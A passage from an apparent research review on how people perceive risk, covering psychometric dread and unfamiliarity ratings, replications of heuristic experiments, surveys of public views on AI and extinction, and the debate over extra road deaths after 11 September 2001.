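| Food colouring | 17 | −0.5 | +2.1 |

Dread raises people's ratings of risk, but the ratings still reflect what people know about the major causes of death. People dread nuclear power more than anything else on the list and rate it second for risk. They dread flying far more than driving, yet they rate driving as riskier, and driving does kill more people. Smoking scores below average on dread but near the top for risk.

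### Experts and the public

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein also gave the 30 items to students, members of a business club and 15 professional risk assessors. The League members ranked nuclear power first for riskiness, while the professionals ranked it 20th. But the League members ranked X-rays only 22nd, while the professionals ranked them seventh. The two groups were much closer on cars (second and first) and smoking (fourth and second).

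According to a summary in *Aggregate, Disaggregate, and Hybrid Analyses of Ecological Risk Perceptions* (Willis, DeKay and colleagues, 2005), positions on the map accounted for about 50 to 61 per cent of the variation in the three lay groups' average ratings, but only about 4 per cent for the professionals. The professionals' ratings followed the expected number of deaths instead.

League members and students estimated that nuclear power would kill fewer people in an average year than anything else on the list, but many of them thought it could kill tens of thousands in a disastrous year. Their ratings seem to reflect the disastrous year rather than a simple mistake about deaths. Whether that year deserves so much weight is partly a question of values.

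Lennart Sjöberg, a Swedish psychologist and the method's most persistent critic, rejected the view that grew out of this comparison, that experts are objective and laypeople emotional. In *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, he argued that experts' perceptions of risk have the same structure and level as everyone else's, except when they are responsible for managing the risk, in which case they judge it to be far smaller than the public does. Fifteen people are a small sample for a general claim about experts. The professionals may also have understood "risk" to mean annual deaths, as their training would suggest, in which case their ratings reflect how they use the word and are weak evidence of their objectivity.

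### The study repeated

Fox-Glassman and Weber recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. They kept 75, of whom only 33 judged risk. The participants were more varied than the League members, though more Democratic than the country as a whole. Even so, their ranking of the hazards by riskiness correlated at 0.83 with the 1978 ranking, and their ranking by benefits correlated at 0.91.

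Some hazards were rated differently in 2013 than in 1978. Nuclear power had been an outlier on both dread and unfamiliarity, but by 2013 it ranked only tenth out of 30 on unfamiliarity. Commercial aviation had become less dreaded, while vaccination had become both more dreaded and less familiar. Participants thought that scientists understood the risks of vaccines much better than the people receiving them did, and this gap was the widest for any hazard on the list.

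The dread factor's share of the variation rose from 21 to 37 per cent, while the unfamiliarity factor's share fell from 59 to 47 per cent. Fox-Glassman and Weber conclude that dread has more influence than it used to and suggest that round-the-clock news may have contributed, but they warn that both samples were too small for a proper numerical comparison. The content of the dread factor also changed. In 1978 it mostly reflected how likely a mishap was to be fatal, with a weight of 0.91 for fatality and only 0.03 for involuntariness, and gut-level dread counted slightly more towards the unfamiliarity factor. So some of dread's apparent growth comes from qualities that moved from the unfamiliarity factor to the dread factor. The now standard version, in which dread includes lack of control and lack of choice, comes from Slovic's later studies, not the original one.

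In the 2013 data, hazards seemed riskier the more dreaded and the more familiar they were, and the two effects were about equal in size. The hazards that seemed riskiest, such as handguns, were both dreaded and well understood. The familiarity finding conflicts with the popular account, given in the recent research review *High impact low probability events*, that rare catastrophes seem so threatening because they score high on both dread and unfamiliarity. Sjöberg had also concluded that novelty matters little.

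The evidence on single qualities is much less reliable. When Fox-Glassman and Weber entered all nine qualities in one model, dread and fatality no longer predicted riskiness, while newer hazards and more controllable ones came out as riskier. With nine overlapping predictors and 30 hazards, such results can easily change sign from one study to the next.

The participants also said whether each hazard was too risky, acceptable or safe enough that it could be riskier. In 1978, half of all the answers were "too risky", which is evidence against Starr's assumption that society had already found a tolerable balance. By 2013 the share had fallen to 26 per cent, perhaps because many of the technologies had become safer. But ratings of riskiness also no longer predicted which hazards people wanted to make safer. On average, participants rated the risk of handguns as about acceptable but thought skiing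 should be seven to twelve times safer. Americans are unlikely to hold that view. Participants in a pilot had found this part of the study taxing, so confusion may explain some of the result.

### What averages hide

Sjöberg mainly objected that the psychometric model leaves most of the variation in perceived risk unexplained. The high figures above describe averages over many people, which hide the differences between individuals. When Slovic and his colleagues reanalysed their own data one hazard at a time, comparing individuals, the correlation between dread and riskiness dropped from 0.68 to an average of 0.19. In a study of 36 hazards, Sjöberg found that nine psychometric scales explained an average of 22 per cent of the differences between people's ratings and never more than 43 per cent. Other researchers got similar results, including 14 per cent for nuclear weapons in one American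 state.

Willis and colleagues reply that these studies both stopped averaging people's ratings and changed the question. The original studies examined why people rate nuclear power above bicycles, while the later ones mostly examined why some people rate nuclear power higher than others do. A quality of a hazard could explain the first difference very well and the second hardly at all. For example, if everyone agrees that a reactor accident could kill thousands, that belief can't explain why some people worry about it more than others.

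The fair test is to keep the original question and analyse each person's ratings separately. Willis and colleagues found only four relevant studies. In one, from 1988, seven qualities explained a median of 94 per cent of the variation in average ratings and 69 per cent for single participants. That study's design was unusually likely to produce high figures, because participants rated unnamed hazards from descriptions of those same qualities. In another, the average correlation between riskiness and the qualities fell from 0.53 to 0.28 when people were analysed separately. Random inconsistency could produce a drop of that size if about half of the variation in each person's ratings were noise. Willis and colleagues then had 30 people each rate 34 environmental hazards. The qualities again explained less of the variation in individual ratings than in averages, but the difference was much smaller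 than critics usually report.

Sjöberg is therefore right that the map explains little about why neighbours disagree over a nuclear power station. It better explains why people as a group consider the station riskier than an X-ray machine.

The nine qualities predict how risky people judge hazards to be, but they may not divide as reliably into two factors, dread and unfamiliarity. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected ratings of 1,004 hazards, with one sample of 1,506 people judging riskiness and another of 2,360 judging the nine qualities. The qualities predicted 82 per cent of the variation in average riskiness. But one factor dominated, and some ratings of newness and knowledge were as closely related to it as to the second factor. *Public health crisis as a stress test* similarly reports that in American ratings of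 covid-19, mpox and the vaccines against them, the nine qualities did not always separate into dread and unfamiliarity.

### Whether "dread" measures a feeling

Most of the ratings that make up the dread factor describe the hazard, not the rater's own fear. A person can calmly judge that a reactor accident would kill many people and that bystanders neither chose the risk nor could prevent the accident. Even the one question that mentions dread is about whether "people" have great dread of the hazard, so someone who feels none could truthfully give the highest rating.

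In his doctoral thesis, *Judging dread* (2015), Melvyn Griffiths tested whether emotional wording changes dread ratings, using 1,838 people from 28 countries. Some answered emotionally worded versions of the dread questions and others answered neutral ones. Emotional wording affected ratings of personal control and voluntary choice, but not estimates of how severe the consequences would be, which influenced the dread factor much more. Griffiths concluded that the factor is mainly an unemotional measure of severity, and that emotion affects it separately through control and choice. Sjöberg had likewise objected that researchers had not measured dread properly.

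Wording is a fairly weak way to change how somebody feels about a hazard, so severity could still reflect emotion that the experiment failed to shift. Hussain and colleagues instead used existing ratings of how pleasant, frightening or sad people find thousands of words. These emotional ratings were related to the riskiness of the hazards. The nine psychometric qualities accounted for much of that relationship but left a noticeable part unexplained, so the standard questions seem to capture only some of what people feel. A high score on dread shows that people consider a hazard deadly, uncontrollable and imposed on them, but not necessarily that they are frightened.

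### Who rates risks low

In 1994, James Flynn, Slovic and C. K. Mertz analysed a survey of about 1,500 Americans and found that white men rated almost every hazard as less risky than white women or non-white people of either sex did. This became known as the "white male effect". Most of it came from about 30 per cent of the white men, who gave very low ratings. These men had more education and higher incomes than other people, were more conservative, and trusted institutions and experts more. The remaining white men answered much like everyone else, which makes a biological explanation unlikely.

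The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky had already offered a possible explanation for such a pattern in *Risk and Culture* (1982). They argued that people fear whatever threatens their preferred way of organising society. Egalitarians readily believe that industry is dangerous because the blame falls on powerful companies. Individualists resist this belief because it invites regulation, and people who favour hierarchy resist it because it casts doubt on those in charge.

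In early tests, Sjöberg found that questionnaires measuring these worldviews explained only around 5 to 10 per cent of the variation in perceived risk. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues simplified the theory to two scales, one running from hierarchy to equality and the other from individualism to community. In a survey of about 1,800 Americans, published in 2007, they found that the white male effect for environmental risks and guns came mainly from white men with hierarchical or individualistic views. Kahan argues that people dismiss claims of danger that would discredit activities their standing depends on.

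Kahan's team also ran an experiment on nanotechnology, which few Americans knew much about at the time. People who received no information had similar opinions whatever their worldview. Among those who read a balanced account of risks and benefits, individualistic and hierarchical readers became more favourable and egalitarian readers less so. If this generalises, teaching people about a new technology may not bring their opinions closer together. However, the worldview scales overlap a good deal with ordinary political ideology, so how much the cultural theory adds is debatable.

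Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, see support for Douglas and Wildavsky's cultural theory in a survey of 5,255 American adults. They sorted respondents into four groups by their answers about AI. The two largest were "Concerned Pragmatists" (43 per cent) and "Extreme Alarm" (29 per cent). The more a group worried about AI, the more serious it considered local driving hazards such as speeding. But a generally anxious temperament, or a habit of choosing strong answers, would produce the same pattern. Cultural theory predicts that people fear some dangers and dismiss others, so alarm about everything is weak evidence for it. According to Rafe and colleagues, earlier surveys tend to find more concern about AI among conservatives. Kahan's hierarchical and individualistic respondents, by contrast, played down environmental risks.

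### Where AI falls

Researchers often assume that AI is high on both axes. Rafe and colleagues, for instance, call it "prototypically high in novelty and low in perceived controllability", but they did not ask respondents about either quality. Hussain and colleagues included AI among their 1,004 hazards and used all nine scales. But they finished collecting ratings in October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT launched, so the results describe opinions of a technology that most people had hardly used.

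No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have applied the full method to AI. The closest is *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues, 2025). In its April 2025 survey, 300 Italian workers, about half of them in information technology, rated seven digital hazards from 1 to 7 for riskiness and for each of nine qualities.

| Hazard | Rated riskiness | Dread | Unfamiliarity |
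|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of passwords and bank details | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 |
| Identity theft | 6.28 | 4.60 | 3.36 |
| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 |
| Phishing | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 |
| Sharing information on social media | 5.35 | 4.26 | 3.56 |
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 |
| Browsing the internet | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 |

Generative AI was easily the least familiar hazard, but it ranked fourth out of seven on dread and second from last on riskiness. Carbone and colleagues place it in the quadrant for high dread and high unfamiliarity, which is accurate relative to the middle of the scale. But malware and identity theft scored higher on dread, and the study did not include nuclear power for comparison. People who dreaded generative AI more rated it as riskier (a correlation of 0.47), but people who found it less familiar did not (−0.05). This agrees with the 2013 American results,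 in which unfamiliarity did not raise ratings of risk.

Carbone and colleagues departed from the standard method by deciding beforehand which qualities counted as dread and which as unfamiliarity, and by replacing the question about killing many people at once with one about how many people are exposed to the risk. Their seven hazards were also too few to map differences between hazards as Slovic did. A more important limit is that they defined AI as software that produces text, images and video, with ChatGPT as an example, so participants were not rating an AI system that escapes human control or helps someone build a weapon.

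Other recent studies cover a wider range of AI risks but don't measure these qualities. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), members of the public rated 71 statements about AI for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. They saw the greatest risk in criminals misusing AI, followed by AI supervising private life and AI determining warfare. AI specialists rated the same scenarios as more likely on average than the public did, but less risky and more beneficial, according to PsyPost's *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*. Sjöberg would expect people to judge their own field this way, but the specialists may also know something that the public doesn't, and there are no death statistics to settle the matter. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) covers 18 large-scale dangers,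 including the collapse of civilisation, but American voters and experts rated only how likely each was and how severe its impact would be. *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk* applies the psychometric approach to tasks that AI might perform, but measures only how subjective each task is and how much harm errors could do.

The research gap is widest for the most capable systems. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and found that almost none of the empirical ones covered artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad human-level ability. Another review, *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025), found that research on specialised AI concentrates on health, consumer behaviour and finance. An AI catastrophe would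 presumably score very high on dread, since machines killing large numbers of people against their will would meet most of the definition. The Italian workers' moderate ratings of chatbots and image generators do not indicate how people would rate that scenario.

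## Experiments on feeling, memory and large numbers

Ratings show which hazards people call risky, but not how they reach those judgements. Psychologists have proposed that people use several mental shortcuts, and they test each one by changing a single thing, such as how easily examples come to mind or how horrible an outcome is, to see whether judgements change. Most of these experiments use letters of the alphabet, small sums of money or familiar technologies rather than catastrophes, so their results apply to nuclear war only if people think about it in the same way.

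### Ease of recall

In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) introduced the idea of availability, which is judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. This usually works, because common things are easier to recall. It should fail when something other than frequency makes the examples memorable.

In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known test of how ease of recall affects estimates of frequency, 152 people judged whether the letters K, L, N, R and V each appear more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but words that begin with K come to mind more readily than words with K third, such as "bike". Of the participants, 105 thought that most of the five letters were more common in first place, and the median guess for each letter was that it appeared there twice as often as in third.

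In another experiment, people listened to a recording of 39 names. Some lists had 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and others had the reverse. People who tried to recall the names remembered about 12 of the 19 famous ones and 8 of the 20 less famous ones. Another 99 people judged whether their list had more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. The usual explanation of why people overestimate tornado deaths is similar, with headlines making those deaths easier to recall, as fame did for the names.

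Later researchers have found much weaker effects. FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one repeat of the 1973 work, from the 2016 project Many Labs 3. About 52 per cent of its 3,088 participants judged most of the letters more common in first place than in third, against 69 per cent in 1973, and participants leaned towards third place for the letter N. FORRT still counts the repeat as a success, because participants' estimates of the ratio leaned more clearly towards first place. For the names, two experiments with 195 Canadian students produced an effect of about a seventh of a standard deviation, and only under one of two methods of analysis.

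Neither task shows whether people judge by how easily examples come to mind or by how many they recall, because someone who recalls famous women easily also recalls more of them. In 1991 Norbert Schwarz and his colleagues separated the two by asking people to describe either six or twelve occasions on which they had been assertive, and then to rate their own assertiveness. Most people can think of six but struggle to reach twelve. If people judged by the number of examples, those who listed twelve should have rated themselves more assertive. Schwarz's team reported that they rated themselves less assertive, as expected if people judge by ease.

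In *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017) combined 263 of the similar experiments that followed and found a medium-sized effect. How easy people said the task had been accounted for between a third and a half of it. They also found signs that journals had favoured positive results, and this bias could account for up to a third of the effect.

The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack thinks it could account for all of it. In Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021), he reanalysed the same data. If small studies reach print only when they find something large, effects will rise with the statistical uncertainty of each study:

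observed effect = a + b × standard error

Here *a* is the expected effect in a study so large that it has no sampling error. Weingarten and Hutchinson had given every result equal weight, including seven from samples of fewer than ten people, six of them from a single dissertation on children. When Schimmack weighted the results by sample size, *a* fell from 0.115 to 0.006, on a scale close to that of a correlation, and was no longer distinguishable from zero. He also collected 128 published tests, of which 83 per cent were statistically significant. He estimated that the figure would have been only 8 per cent if researchers had published every test they ran.

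Schimmack is a severe critic of social psychology, and corrections for publication bias depend on assumptions, but two large replications of the assertiveness experiment support him. David Yeager and his colleagues found no effect in a nationally representative sample of about 1,300 people, and neither did Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer with 661. In three of Groncki and colleagues' four experiments, most of them about eyewitnesses' confidence, participants found the harder task harder, but this didn't change their judgements.

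Assertiveness may be a poor choice for testing the effect of ease of recall, since people have settled views of their own character. Schimmack accepts that ease could matter when people have little else to go on, as when they judge how expensive a shop is. Estimating the death toll of an obscure disease might be another such case. The looser idea that people judge from whatever examples they can recall has better support. It fits Pachur's finding that deaths among people's own acquaintances predicted their estimates.

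### Liking a thing and thinking it safe

People usually rate technologies they see as more beneficial as less risky. Across real technologies, risk and benefit should be unrelated or rise together, because useful technologies can be dangerous or safe, but few people would put up with one that was both dangerous and useless. Melissa Finucane, Slovic and two colleagues proposed in 2000 that people rely on the affect heuristic, judging both risk and benefit from the same feeling. If so, telling people only about a technology's benefits should change how risky they think it is.

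In one experiment, people rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short text about each, and rated them again. Each person's texts covered only risks or only benefits, and described them as high or low. For instance, one text on the low benefits of natural gas explained that gas can't run lights or refrigerators, and gave no information about its risks.

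*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated this experiment with the original texts and 1,552 people in the United States and Britain, who gave ratings from 1 to 10.

| What the text described | Rating the text did not address | Predicted change | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | Benefit | Down | −1.01 |
| Low risk | Benefit | Up | +0.74 |
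| High benefit | Risk | Down | −0.62 |
| Low benefit | Risk | Up | −0.14 |

Three of the four predictions held. For example, people who learned that a technology was useful also came to think it safer, though the text had not mentioned safety. The fourth failed, because people who learned that a technology was not much use did not come to think it more dangerous. The original data seem to lack this effect too. Efendic and colleagues also reproduced the original study's main result, a strong negative correlation between changes in perceived risk and perceived benefit (−0.87 in the American sample and −0.84 in the British one, against −0.74 in the original). These correlations are based on 12 group results in each sample, not on individuals, so they overstate how closely the two ratings are linked in any one person.

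The effect is therefore fairly solid, but its explanation is less certain. As Efendic and colleagues point out, neither team showed that a change in one rating altered the other through people's feelings. Many people may take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good", and so give the same overall opinion twice. The failed prediction could also reflect reasoning, since people may infer that nobody would tolerate a dangerous technology with few benefits. In a separate experiment, Finucane's team found that ratings of risk and benefit became more strongly opposed when people had to answer quickly. We would expect this if people relied on gut feeling, but also if they used any other mental shortcut.

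### Paying to avoid a shock

Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee argued in 2001 that strong feelings make people less sensitive to probability. They asked people how much they would pay to avoid a hypothetical risk of either losing $20 or getting a painful but not dangerous electric shock. These were the median answers.

| | 1 per cent chance | 99 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
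| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

When the probability rose from 1 per cent to near certainty, the amount people would pay to avoid the loss rose 18-fold, while the amount they would pay to avoid the shock rose by less than half. If avoiding an almost certain shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of one should be worth about 10 cents, but people offered about $7. In a companion experiment, most people preferred $50 to a kiss from their favourite film star when either was certain, but most preferred the kiss when they had only a 1 per cent chance of getting what they chose.

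Many Labs 2, a replication project published in 2018, repeated the kiss experiment with several thousand people and did not find the reversal. The project did not include the shock experiment, but feeling may not be the reason for the shock prices. Peter McGraw, Eldar Shafir and Alexander Todorov argued in 2010 that people can easily scale a sum of money by a probability because the sum is already a number, while a shock is not. They reported that responses to probability were similarly flat for ordinary goods that arouse little emotion.

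The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the idea influential under the name "probability neglect". In a 2002 article, he described asking law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from drinking water. The risk was one in 100,000 for some and one in a million for others, and some read a gruesome account of the disease. The offers differed by much less than a factor of ten, particularly among students who had read the gruesome account. Sunstein argued that after a terrorist attack people fix on the worst case and demand protection almost regardless of cost, and that governments should weigh costs against benefits before giving in. He warned that campaigners can exploit the same weakness by describing the worst case vividly. Fear-based messages may not keep working, however.

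Sunstein applied the idea mostly to excessive fear, but insensitivity to probability can also produce too little fear. Someone who worries about as much when the odds are one in a million as when they are one in ten is probably too worried in the first case and not worried enough in the second.

### The same lives in a larger disaster

People who barely register a change in probability may do the same with a change in the number of deaths. Slovic and his colleagues call this psychophysical numbing, by analogy with the way a candle lights up a dark room but makes no visible difference in a bright one. In a study published in 1997 by David Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and two others, people valued sending clean water to a Rwandan refugee camp more when the camp held 11,000 people than when it held 250,000, although the water would save 4,500 lives in either case.

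A simple formula produces this result. Suppose the badness of a disaster grows with the square root of the deaths:

badness = √deaths

The square root is only for illustration. If everyone in each camp would otherwise die, saving 4,500 people in the smaller camp reduces the badness from 105 to 81, a drop of 24. Saving 4,500 in the larger camp reduces it from 500 to about 495.5, a drop of about 4.5, so saving the same number of people counts for less than a fifth as much.

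In the same set of studies, people decided how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when the disease threatened 15,000 people, but 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. These respondents would apparently fund an institute that saved 10,000 people from the rarer disease but not one that saved 50,000 from the more common one.

Numbness may not be the cause. The 4,500 refugees were 41 per cent of the smaller camp and under 2 per cent of the larger one, and people may judge aid by the share of a problem it solves. That is still a poor way to value lives, but it doesn't require emotional numbness.

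Large numbers can also have the opposite effect and make a risk seem greater, at least when they replace small ones. In *How to make a risk seem riskier*, Bonner and Newell (2008) gave 48 Australian students death rates for 11 causes, as deaths per day in one session and deaths per year in another, a week apart. The average risk rating for every cause was higher in the yearly version, although "100 people every day" and "36,500 people every year" are the same rate. On a scale from 0 to 25, car accidents were rated 13.1 with the daily figures and 16.4 with the yearly ones. Bonner and Newell think that people respond to the raw number and don't allow enough for the period it covers. However, 18 of the 48 students gave higher ratings on average to the daily figures.

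### Extinction and near-extinction

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, gave the public a version of a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. It has three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and a catastrophe that kills everyone. Most people rank them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked which step is worse, from no catastrophe to 80 per cent dead, or from 80 per cent to 100. Parfit expected most people to choose the first. He thought the second was far worse, because survivors could rebuild, while extinction would also prevent future generations from existing.

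He was right about most people. Only 23 per cent of the British participants who had ranked the outcomes in the expected order thought the last step was worse. Schubert and colleagues describe people who gave this answer as finding extinction "uniquely bad". They gave other participants altered versions in which the victims were zebras, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them, or a note reminded readers to consider the long-term consequences. In a fourth altered version, called "utopia", humanity goes on to a very long and happy future unless everyone dies. They then repeated all five versions with Americans and two with Oxford students. The table gives the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad.

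| Version | British adults | American adults | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23 | 19 | 37 |
| Zebras | 44 | 35 | |
| Sterility | 47 | 29 | |
| Reminder of the long term | 50 | 39 | |
| Utopia | 77 | 67 | 77 |

The main result and the effect of the utopia version held in all three samples. The effect of the sterility version is less certain, because among Americans its difference from the plain version narrowly missed statistical significance. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people concentrate on the immediate victims and don't spontaneously think about the future that extinction would cut off. The zebra version supports the point about victims if people feel less for zebras than for humans. The reminder is weaker evidence, because the researchers told participants what to consider and nearly told them what to answer.

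The percentages leave out everyone who ranked the outcomes in some other order, including a third of the Oxford students who saw the plain version. If they are counted as not finding extinction uniquely bad, the Oxford figures become 24 per cent for the plain version and 65 per cent for the utopia version, so the gap remains.

The majority's answer isn't obviously a mistake, either. In a world of about 8 billion people, going from no deaths to 80 per cent kills 6.4 billion and going from 80 per cent to extinction kills another 1.6 billion, so anyone who counts only deaths should say the first step is worse. The answer is wrong only if the lives of people who don't yet exist also count, and philosophers disagree about that. Schubert and colleagues also tested 71 people who considered reducing extinction risks the most important cause. Of those who saw the plain version and gave the expected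 ranking, 86 per cent found extinction uniquely bad. But the researchers recruited these participants partly through the newsletter of the effective altruism movement, where Parfit's argument is well known, so many had probably seen the question before.

In the first of these studies, 78 per cent of Americans called human extinction bad, and most felt strongly that humanity should prevent it. It is less clear what they would give up to prevent it. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), 63 per cent of one American sample agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. When another sample ranked it among eight issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes.

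Coleman and colleagues also tested whether people take the scale of extinction into account. They asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction would have to be this century before reducing the risk should be the top priority. The median answer was 20 per cent, which amounts to 1.6 billion expected deaths at today's population. Some participants first answered the same question about a danger to a city of a million people, and their median for extinction was 9.5 per cent. The comparison evidently made them more sensitive to scale, but it did not make them more willing to move resources from current problems to preventing extinction.

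In another experiment, 10 to 15 minutes of training in how to multiply probabilities by consequences had no effect on priorities either, though it lowered people's median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12 to 5 per cent. Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed. That is hard to reconcile with the gap between the untrained groups in the two experiments, which were more than a point apart on the same seven-point scale. One leaned slightly towards preventing extinction and the other slightly towards current problems. Priorities may shift easily with the wording and order of the questions but not with arguments about expected deaths.

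### Too much fear or too little

These mechanisms make conflicting predictions about nuclear war. Most people detest nuclear weapons, so the affect heuristic predicts that they will overstate the risk, and probability neglect predicts that they will stay frightened however unlikely a war is. Availability could raise or lower their estimates. Films and news reports supply vivid images of nuclear war, but almost nobody alive has been through a nuclear attack, so people who judge by their own experience would recall no examples. Numbing predicts too little concern, since a war that killed 500 million people would trouble them hardly more than one that killed 50 million.

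Even if every one of these effects had replicated perfectly, adding them up would not show how accurately people judge risk, because experiments of this kind measure only the difference between two groups. Efendic's participants lowered their ratings of risk by 0.62 points after reading about benefits, but the experiment cannot show whether their ratings were more accurate before or after.

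## What people did after disasters

After a disaster, some people die because of decisions such as whether to board a plane or turn on the heating, whereas people in laboratory experiments seldom stand to lose anything by their answers. Researchers treat disasters as natural experiments, comparing what happened afterwards with an estimate of what would otherwise have happened, based on earlier years or less affected places. But a disaster also brings closures, new rules and official advice, and their effects are hard to separate from those of fear.

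### The road deaths after 11 September

Soon after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, the psychologist David Myers suggested that Americans who were afraid to fly would drive instead, and that some would die on the road. Gerd Gigerenzer, also a psychologist, tested this on three months of data in *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004) and extended the analysis to 18 months in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (2006). By "dread risk" he means an unlikely event that kills many people at once, not the fear it causes, which he did not measure.

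Americans flew less. Airlines' passenger miles were 20 per cent lower in October 2001 than a year earlier, 17 per cent lower in November and 12 per cent lower in December. Nobody records how many people drive because they don't want to fly, so Gigerenzer looked at total miles driven, especially on rural interstate highways, which carry much of the long-distance traffic. The table gives the percentage growth in miles driven from the same month of the previous year.

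| Period | All roads | Rural interstates |
|---|---|---|
| January to August 2001 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| October to December 2001 | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| January to March 2002 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| April to September 2002 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| October 2002 to March 2003 | 0.5 | −0.2 |

He then compared fatal crashes in each month with the average for that month in 1996–2000, when the numbers had been very stable. The first eight months of 2001 had run about nine crashes a month above that average, so he allowed for nine extra. Even so, every month from October 2001 to September 2002 exceeded the baseline, by 317 crashes in the last three months of 2001 and 1,188 in the following nine. Each fatal crash killed 1.06 people on average:

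extra deaths = (317 + 1,188) × 1.06 ≈ 1,595

That is about six times the 256 people who, by his count, died on the four hijacked planes.

The timing fits his explanation less well than the total does. The surplus averaged 106 crashes a month in late 2001 and 132 a month over the next nine months, with peaks in January and March 2002. If people died because they were driving instead of flying, the worst months should have been the first ones, when rural interstate traffic grew fastest and air travel was furthest below normal.

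### How many deaths, and why

Gigerenzer's first paper estimated 353 extra road deaths in the last three months of 2001, but other researchers' estimates were much higher. Michael Sivak and Michael Flannagan projected road deaths from the trend in the earlier months of 2000 and 2001, and found 1,018 more than expected in the last three months of 2001, according to the University of Michigan's *Roadway deaths up after 9/11 due largely to local driving* (2004). Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon's *Driving fatalities after 9/11* controlled for time trends, weather and road conditions, and estimated 344 extra deaths a month in late 2001 and about 2,170 in total as the effect faded. Their published version gives 327 a month and up to 2,300 in total. The estimates for the same three months differ by a factor of about three, depending on what each team treated as a normal year.

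A team led by Jenny Su, with the psychologist Alexander Rothman, doubted that the September 11 attacks had increased driving at all. According to Ayton, Murray and Hampton (2019) in *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents*, the team pointed out that American driving had grown by an average of 2.91 per cent a year from 1970 to 2004, so growth of just under 3 per cent in late 2001 was ordinary. Su's team found no significant national rise in either miles driven or road deaths. However, driving had grown much more slowly in the months just before the attacks, so the growth in late 2001 looks abnormal compared with those months.

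Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer replied in 2012. Su's test of miles driven used only nine data points, three months in each of three years, and had less than a one-in-four chance of detecting an effect of the size it measured. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer instead analysed the 50 states and Washington, D.C. separately. In the last three months of 2001, monthly driving per inhabitant was an average of 27.2 miles higher than a year earlier, compared with an average yearly rise of 9.9 miles for the same months in the five years before.

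They also examined where driving had increased, using distance from New York as a stand-in for fear because a survey taken days after the attacks had found the most stress near the city. Driving rose more in states closer to New York, but it rose most in states with many miles of major highway per inhabitant. Together, the two factors explained 35 per cent of the variation between states. Road deaths rose more where driving had risen more, but the correlation was only 0.42, which leaves over four fifths of the variation in deaths unexplained.

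The increase in driving was also too small to account for most of the deaths. An additional 17 miles a month for each of about 285 million Americans is roughly 5 billion miles. At the death rate of the time, about 1.5 per 100 million miles, that would mean about 75 more deaths a month, or 220 in three months. This estimate is rough because the 17 miles is an average over states of very different sizes, but it is well below 353 and far below 1,018. Blalock and colleagues estimated a larger rise in driving but could still attribute only about 185 of their 327 monthly deaths to it.

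The remaining deaths can only be explained if driving became more dangerous. Su's team thought stress was responsible. The Association for Psychological Science's *Driving Under the Influence (of Stress)* summarises their finding that road deaths rose significantly only in the Northeast, where fatal crashes involving drink or drugs also increased sharply. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer's own figures give this some support. Deaths per mile driven rose by 4.2 per cent nationally and by 10.7 per cent in the Northeast, after falling in the two previous years. In Israel, fatal crashes rose by about 35 per cent three days after terrorist attacks. Joshua Goldstein, who found this pattern with Guy Stecklov, suggested to Discover magazine that people stay at home at first, then return to the roads before they have recovered from the stress.

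The location of the American deaths is also evidence against a simple switch from planes to cars. Sivak and Flannagan found that local roads accounted for 45 per cent of the increase, and that pedestrians and cyclists bore a disproportionate share of it. On rural interstates, deaths were only 1 per cent higher than expected, although traffic was 4 per cent higher. If someone drives from Boston to Chicago instead of flying, most of the extra danger should be away from the local roads at either end.

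Oliver Kuss objected more generally in *An Example of the Ecological Fallacy?*, a reply to Gigerenzer's first paper. National totals can show that flying fell while road deaths rose, but not that the people who died had given up a flight. Showing that would require the history of each fatal trip, which nobody has collected.

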